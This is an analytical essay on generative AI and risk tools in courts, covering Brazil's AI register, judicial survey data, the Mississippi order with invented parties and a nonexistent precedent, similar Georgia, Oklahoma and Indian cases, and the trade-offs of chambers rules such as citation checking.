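Brazil's National Council of Justice can regulate how courts across the country use AI, and no American body has comparable powers over all US courts. Under the council's Resolution 615, every court must enter its AI tools in a national register called Sinapses, keep records of how it developed and tested them, and periodically audit the high-risk ones. The register doesn't cover tools that nobody enters in it, such as a chatbot that a judge uses through a personal account.

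The new Brazilian rules took full effect only in July 2025. They establish who must carry out audits, but they are not evidence that the audits have found faults or led courts to withdraw a tool. There is such evidence on a smaller scale from Pennsylvania, where the Sentencing Commission changed its statewide tool after an outside audit.

When an audit misses a fault, central control can make the effects more widespread. Allegheny County's faulty database queries affected families in one county. The same fault in a platform like Jiangxi's could affect every court in a province, and no neighbouring court would have a different tool whose results might reveal the problem. An administration that has built a tool and advertised its success also has less reason to look for faults. Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as the Ewert case showed.

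What the auditors are looking for also matters. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia. They argue that common-law courts understand reliability as accuracy in the individual case, which the parties can contest, while Chinese courts understand it as the reliability of the whole system under central oversight. Similarly, they argue that transparency helps parties challenge results in common-law courts, while in China it helps supervisors monitor judges. They analyse laws, policies and judicial guidelines, so individual courts may behave differently.

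Challenges by defendants and reviews by a central office miss different kinds of error. A defendant can contest a mistake in his own score but can rarely prove that the tool is biased. A central office can find that bias if it looks for it, but if it checks only whether similar cases receive similar sentences, it will miss a tool that adds two months to every burglar's sentence.

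## What changes when the tool writes the judge's text?

A central office can audit a tool only if it knows that judges are using it. Risk scores reach judges because a legislature, court or county has decided to adopt them, often after a public debate. Generative AI can reach judges without any such decision, because a law clerk, who researches and drafts for a judge, can type a question into a website, and the judge may never find out.

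A score is one number that a judge can weigh against the rest of the file, while a draft contains a summary of the file, a statement of the law and reasons why one side should win. If the draft misstates the complaint, she won't notice unless she reads the complaint itself. Invented precedents are also hard to recognise, because a language model gives them plausible names, years and page numbers.

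### Errors that take minutes to find, and errors that take hours

An invented precedent is the easiest of these errors to catch. A clerk types the citation into a legal database, and if no such case comes up, the draft is wrong. But she has to check every citation. Suppose an order cites 30 cases and two do not exist. If she checks five at random, she has a 31% chance of finding a false one. If she checks 15, she will still miss both about one time in four.

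A false quotation takes longer to find, because she has to open the case and search for the words. To find out that a real case doesn't support the point, she has to read it.

An omitted argument is even harder to catch. Suppose a tenant's brief gives five reasons why an eviction is unlawful, and an AI summary accurately describes four of them. The judge can check every sentence of the summary against the brief without finding a mistake. She will discover the missing reason only if she reads the whole brief, which is the work she was using the summary to avoid. Training may not help much, since it did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka's experiment.

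Known cases of AI errors in court mostly involve false citations, because anyone with a legal database can show that a citation is false. Slanted summaries may be more common, but nobody is counting them.

Drafting also lets judges test their own decisions. A judge who can't write a convincing argument for the result she favors may change her mind. A language model can write a fluent argument for either side, so she could lose this check by using one, even if every statement in the draft is true. The Shenzhen judges who had a model write their reasons took this risk.

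### How many judges use generative AI

Of the 112 federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey, 69 (more than 60%) had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Fewer than a quarter of the judges asked to take part replied. Only 22.4% of those who replied used a tool daily or weekly, while 19.6% did so monthly, 19.6% rarely and 38.4% never.

The survey covered 12 products, including ChatGPT and the AI research tools in the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. Judges used the legal products more than the general ones. The most common uses were legal research, reported by 30.0%, and document review, reported by 15.5%. So the headline figure doesn't mean that most federal judges have had a chatbot write part of a ruling. Response rates varied from 33.7% of bankruptcy judges to 11.8% of appeals court judges.

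Judges reported that their staff used AI for research more than the judges did themselves. Legal research was again the most common use, at 39.8%. The true figure may be higher, since judges could report only the use they knew about.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts study in which every participating judge used generative AI. The participants were early adopters, so the study can't show how common AI use is among judges. Even they found AI most useful for administrative work, such as planning courses and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work.

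### The Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and others sued Mississippi over H.B. 1193, a new law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal district court in Jackson, temporarily barred the state from enforcing it.

His restraining order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and cited declarations from four people who had given none in the case, according to the appeals court opinion quoted in PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026). It also attributed words to the law that are not in it. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that the order described effects on three state universities that the complaint had not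 alleged. These invented effects could have mattered to the result, because plaintiffs normally have to show a threat of serious harm to get such an order.

The law clerk had the first chance to catch the errors. In an October letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that the clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to gather public information from the case file. His chambers normally put every draft through several reviews, including a cite-checking tool, but an early draft went onto the docket (the court's official record of the case) without them. Anyone who compared the draft with the complaint would have noticed that it named the wrong parties. Wingate did not say in the letter whether he read the order before it went out in his name.

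Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors that Wingate's chambers had missed, according to *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi’s anti-DEI law* (Corder, 2025). Two days after the order, the state's attorney general consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate to correct it.

Wingate replaced the order the next day and took the original off the docket. The new version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeals court decision that does not exist. Corder's list of the errors in the state's motion covers the parties, allegations, quotations and declarations, but not this case. Chambers seems to have fixed what the lawyers had pointed out and not checked the rest.

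Reporters at Mississippi Today noticed the false precedent within days, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) noted on 30 July. Wingate therefore had a second public warning, about the corrected order.

The state asked him to restore the original order to the docket and clarify what had happened. He refused on 1 August, calling the errors "clerical" and citing a rule that lets courts correct such mistakes. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked parts of the law until the trial. The injunction incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, so the nonexistent case became part of a second ruling.

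The explanation came only after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate in October. Grassley (2025) objected that invented parties and declarations were not clerical errors. He also pointed to another case assigned to Wingate, in which a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain false citations under oath.

In his reply, Wingate said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. He said he had immediately begun requiring a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a Westlaw printout of every cited case to the final draft. If these measures were in place by August, they did not stop the injunction from incorporating the false precedent, perhaps because nobody rechecked an order the court had already issued. His letter didn't mention that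 the precedent was still there.

### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. Ten days before the hearing, the court told both sides to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over the case because of AI use, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

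At the hearing on 31 August 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the matter was serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). The panel wrote in its opinion that the false precedent in the corrected order came to light at this hearing, although reporters had reported it 13 months earlier.

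On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different district judge. The ruling allowed Mississippi to enforce the blocked parts of the law, subject to any request for a rehearing (Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026)).

Only one of the panel's two sets of complaints was clearly about AI. The other was that Wingate had misapplied the law. The Supreme Court's *Moody* decision requires a court to work out what a challenged law covers, then ask whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) reports that the panel found Wingate had dismissed this test because the plaintiffs had named programmes and books that were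 arguably at risk. A judge could make that mistake without AI, and the injunction might well have been overturned for that reason alone. The panel suggested, in an aside, that an "AI agent" might have produced the bad legal analysis, but the public record doesn't show that.

The decision to replace Wingate depended more directly on the hallucinations. The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The panel doubted that he could set aside his earlier views, because he had cut the invented facts from the order without explaining why it should stand without them. It also reasoned that a judge in his embarrassing position would be tempted to prove that his first answer had been right. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, wrote that she concurred in the last paragraph of the opinion, according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap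 Ever* (2026), so only two of the three judges may have supported the harshest criticism.

The panel could compare the two orders because the state had kept the original and attached it to a motion. Wingate said he had removed the original from the docket so that nobody would cite a flawed draft. He could have prevented that by leaving it there with a clear label, which would also have let others see what had gone wrong.

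The American Civil Liberties Union of Mississippi supported the plaintiffs in this case, and the attorney general represented the state. Reporters and a senator were also following the case. A tenant without a lawyer who received an order full of invented precedents would probably have none of this help.

### Three other courts

AI text can end up in a judge's order even if nobody in her chambers uses AI, because American judges often sign orders that one of the parties has drafted. In September 2025, a Georgia trial judge denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. The order cited at least five cases that do not exist and at least five more that did not support the point they were cited for, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026).

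A prosecutor prepared a proposed order for the judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) links to both the proposed order and the signed one. The proposed order has 37 pages and the signed one has 33, so the judge did not simply sign the prosecutor's version, but the signed order still contained false citations.

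Payne's appeal lawyer missed them too. He apologised to the Georgia Supreme Court and admitted that he sometimes doesn't read every case his opponents cite, according to PJ Media's *Watch Prosecutor Get Caught by Judge in Real Time for Using AI* (2026). The state's chief justice finally raised the problem at a hearing in March 2026, and the prosecution then withdrew nine citations. The district attorney thought AI had probably produced them, although her office had a clear policy against using it, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta prosecutor apologizes to court*.

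An Oklahoma state judge who did his own research told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist (Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026)). A rule that covered only clerks' use of AI would not have applied to him.

A trial judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh relied on invented precedents in a property dispute. The state's High Court accepted that the cases did not exist but let the order stand because it thought the judge had applied the right legal principles. But in early 2026, India's Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct and not just an error in decision-making.

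### Does a false citation matter if the result is right?

McDuff, Wingate and the Andhra Pradesh High Court all argued in some form that a false citation does not make a decision wrong. The argument has some force. Appeals courts often uphold a correct result that a judge reached for bad reasons, because sending the case back would take up everyone's time and change nothing. If an order cites ten cases for a settled rule and one of them is invented, the other nine still support the rule.

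The argument is weaker when the invented material concerns facts, as it did in Mississippi. It also depends on knowing what the judge would have decided without the false material, and the judge's own word is no better evidence of that than it was in *Loomis*. The losing side cannot know this, and may reasonably wonder whether anyone considered its arguments.

Treating every false citation as misconduct gives judges a strong reason to check their orders, but it also gives a judge who finds a mistake a reason to hide it or call it clerical. Courts could reduce that temptation by punishing concealment more severely than an error the judge promptly discloses and explains.

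### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have given judges or clerks AI drafts with planted errors and counted how many they caught. The trial in Pakistan came closest, but it didn't measure whether judges noticed false statements.

An experiment could test McDuff's claim. Researchers would give judges the same file and randomly attach a draft that grants the request or one that refuses it, both without factual errors. If 60% of judges granted the request after reading the first draft and 40% after reading the second, the choice of draft would have changed the result for at least one judge in five. Checking citations could not reveal this influence, because every citation would be real.

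A second version could test omissions. Half the judges would receive a draft that leaves out the losing side's best argument, and researchers would count how many judges mention that argument in their final ruling. Some judges should read the briefs before the draft and others afterwards, since a judge who already knows the arguments is more likely to notice that one is missing.

### Rules for chambers

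Federal judges differ widely on whether to allow AI in chambers. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, about a third permitted or encouraged it, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Clerks in neighbouring chambers may therefore work under opposite rules.

Court-wide rules differ as well. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, recommends that judges and staff independently verify AI output and consider whether to disclose its use. New York's state courts limit judges and staff to AI products that the court system has approved. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges should discuss their AI use with their clerks but are not generally obliged to disclose how they prepared a judgment. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) offers American judges non-binding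 guidelines that represent only the consensus of the five judges and one professor who wrote them.

The American cases give a rough idea of what each kind of rule could have caught:

| Rule | Mississippi | Georgia | Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools only | Depends on the tool and whether the clerk obeyed | Nothing, since the draft came from a prosecutor | Depends on the tool and whether the judge obeyed |
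| Disclosure of AI use | Might have prompted a closer check | Only if it applied to lawyers too | Might have prompted a closer check |
| Review by a second clerk | Probably most errors, if the draft had gone through it | Only if it covered lawyers' drafts | Probably both false citations |
| Looking up every cited case | The false precedent, but not the false parties | The false cases, if it covered lawyers' drafts | Both false citations |

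Looking up every citation is the most dependable of these rules against invented cases, because it works whether or not anyone admits to using AI. Checking 30 citations at three minutes each would take an hour and a half, which is realistic for a federal judge with clerks but not for a Brazilian judge who has less than an hour for each ruling. Software can confirm within seconds that a case exists, though clerks may then stop reading the cases that pass. Wingate's chambers already had a cite-checking tool with built-in AI, but no one ran the faulty draft through it.

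Review also has to be hard to skip. On the day Wingate replaced his order, a federal judge in New Jersey, Julien Neals, withdrew an unrelated opinion that contained fake quotations. MyJoyOnline reported that both judges later told Grassley that staff had used AI and that the decisions had not gone through the usual checks. A court could refuse to docket an order until a named person confirms that the checks are complete.

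A total ban is simpler, and the National Law Review article argues that the legal profession should give up generative AI altogether. But a ban depends on people obeying it, as the Georgia district attorney found. A court that bans AI also loses any benefits, such as the extra cases that trained judges in Pakistan closed.

None of the rules in the table would reliably catch an omitted argument. A court could ask the parties to check for omissions, since they know the arguments best. Some California trial courts already publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, so each side can tell the judge what she has missed. In Mississippi, the lawyers found most of the errors within two days, and a tentative ruling would have let them do so before the order took effect. This method works less well for urgent orders and for people without lawyers, and Payne's case shows that even a lawyer may not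 read the citations.

No court appears to have published an evaluation of any of these rules. Measuring false citations should be easier than evaluating bail decisions, because researchers can look up the cases cited in every order without guessing what a detained defendant would have done. But they would need many orders. If one in 500 contained an invented case, a sample of 1,000 would include about two, far too few to show whether a new rule had halved the rate. Courts would have to run software over all their orders from before and after the change. Someone would still have to read the briefs to measure omitted arguments.
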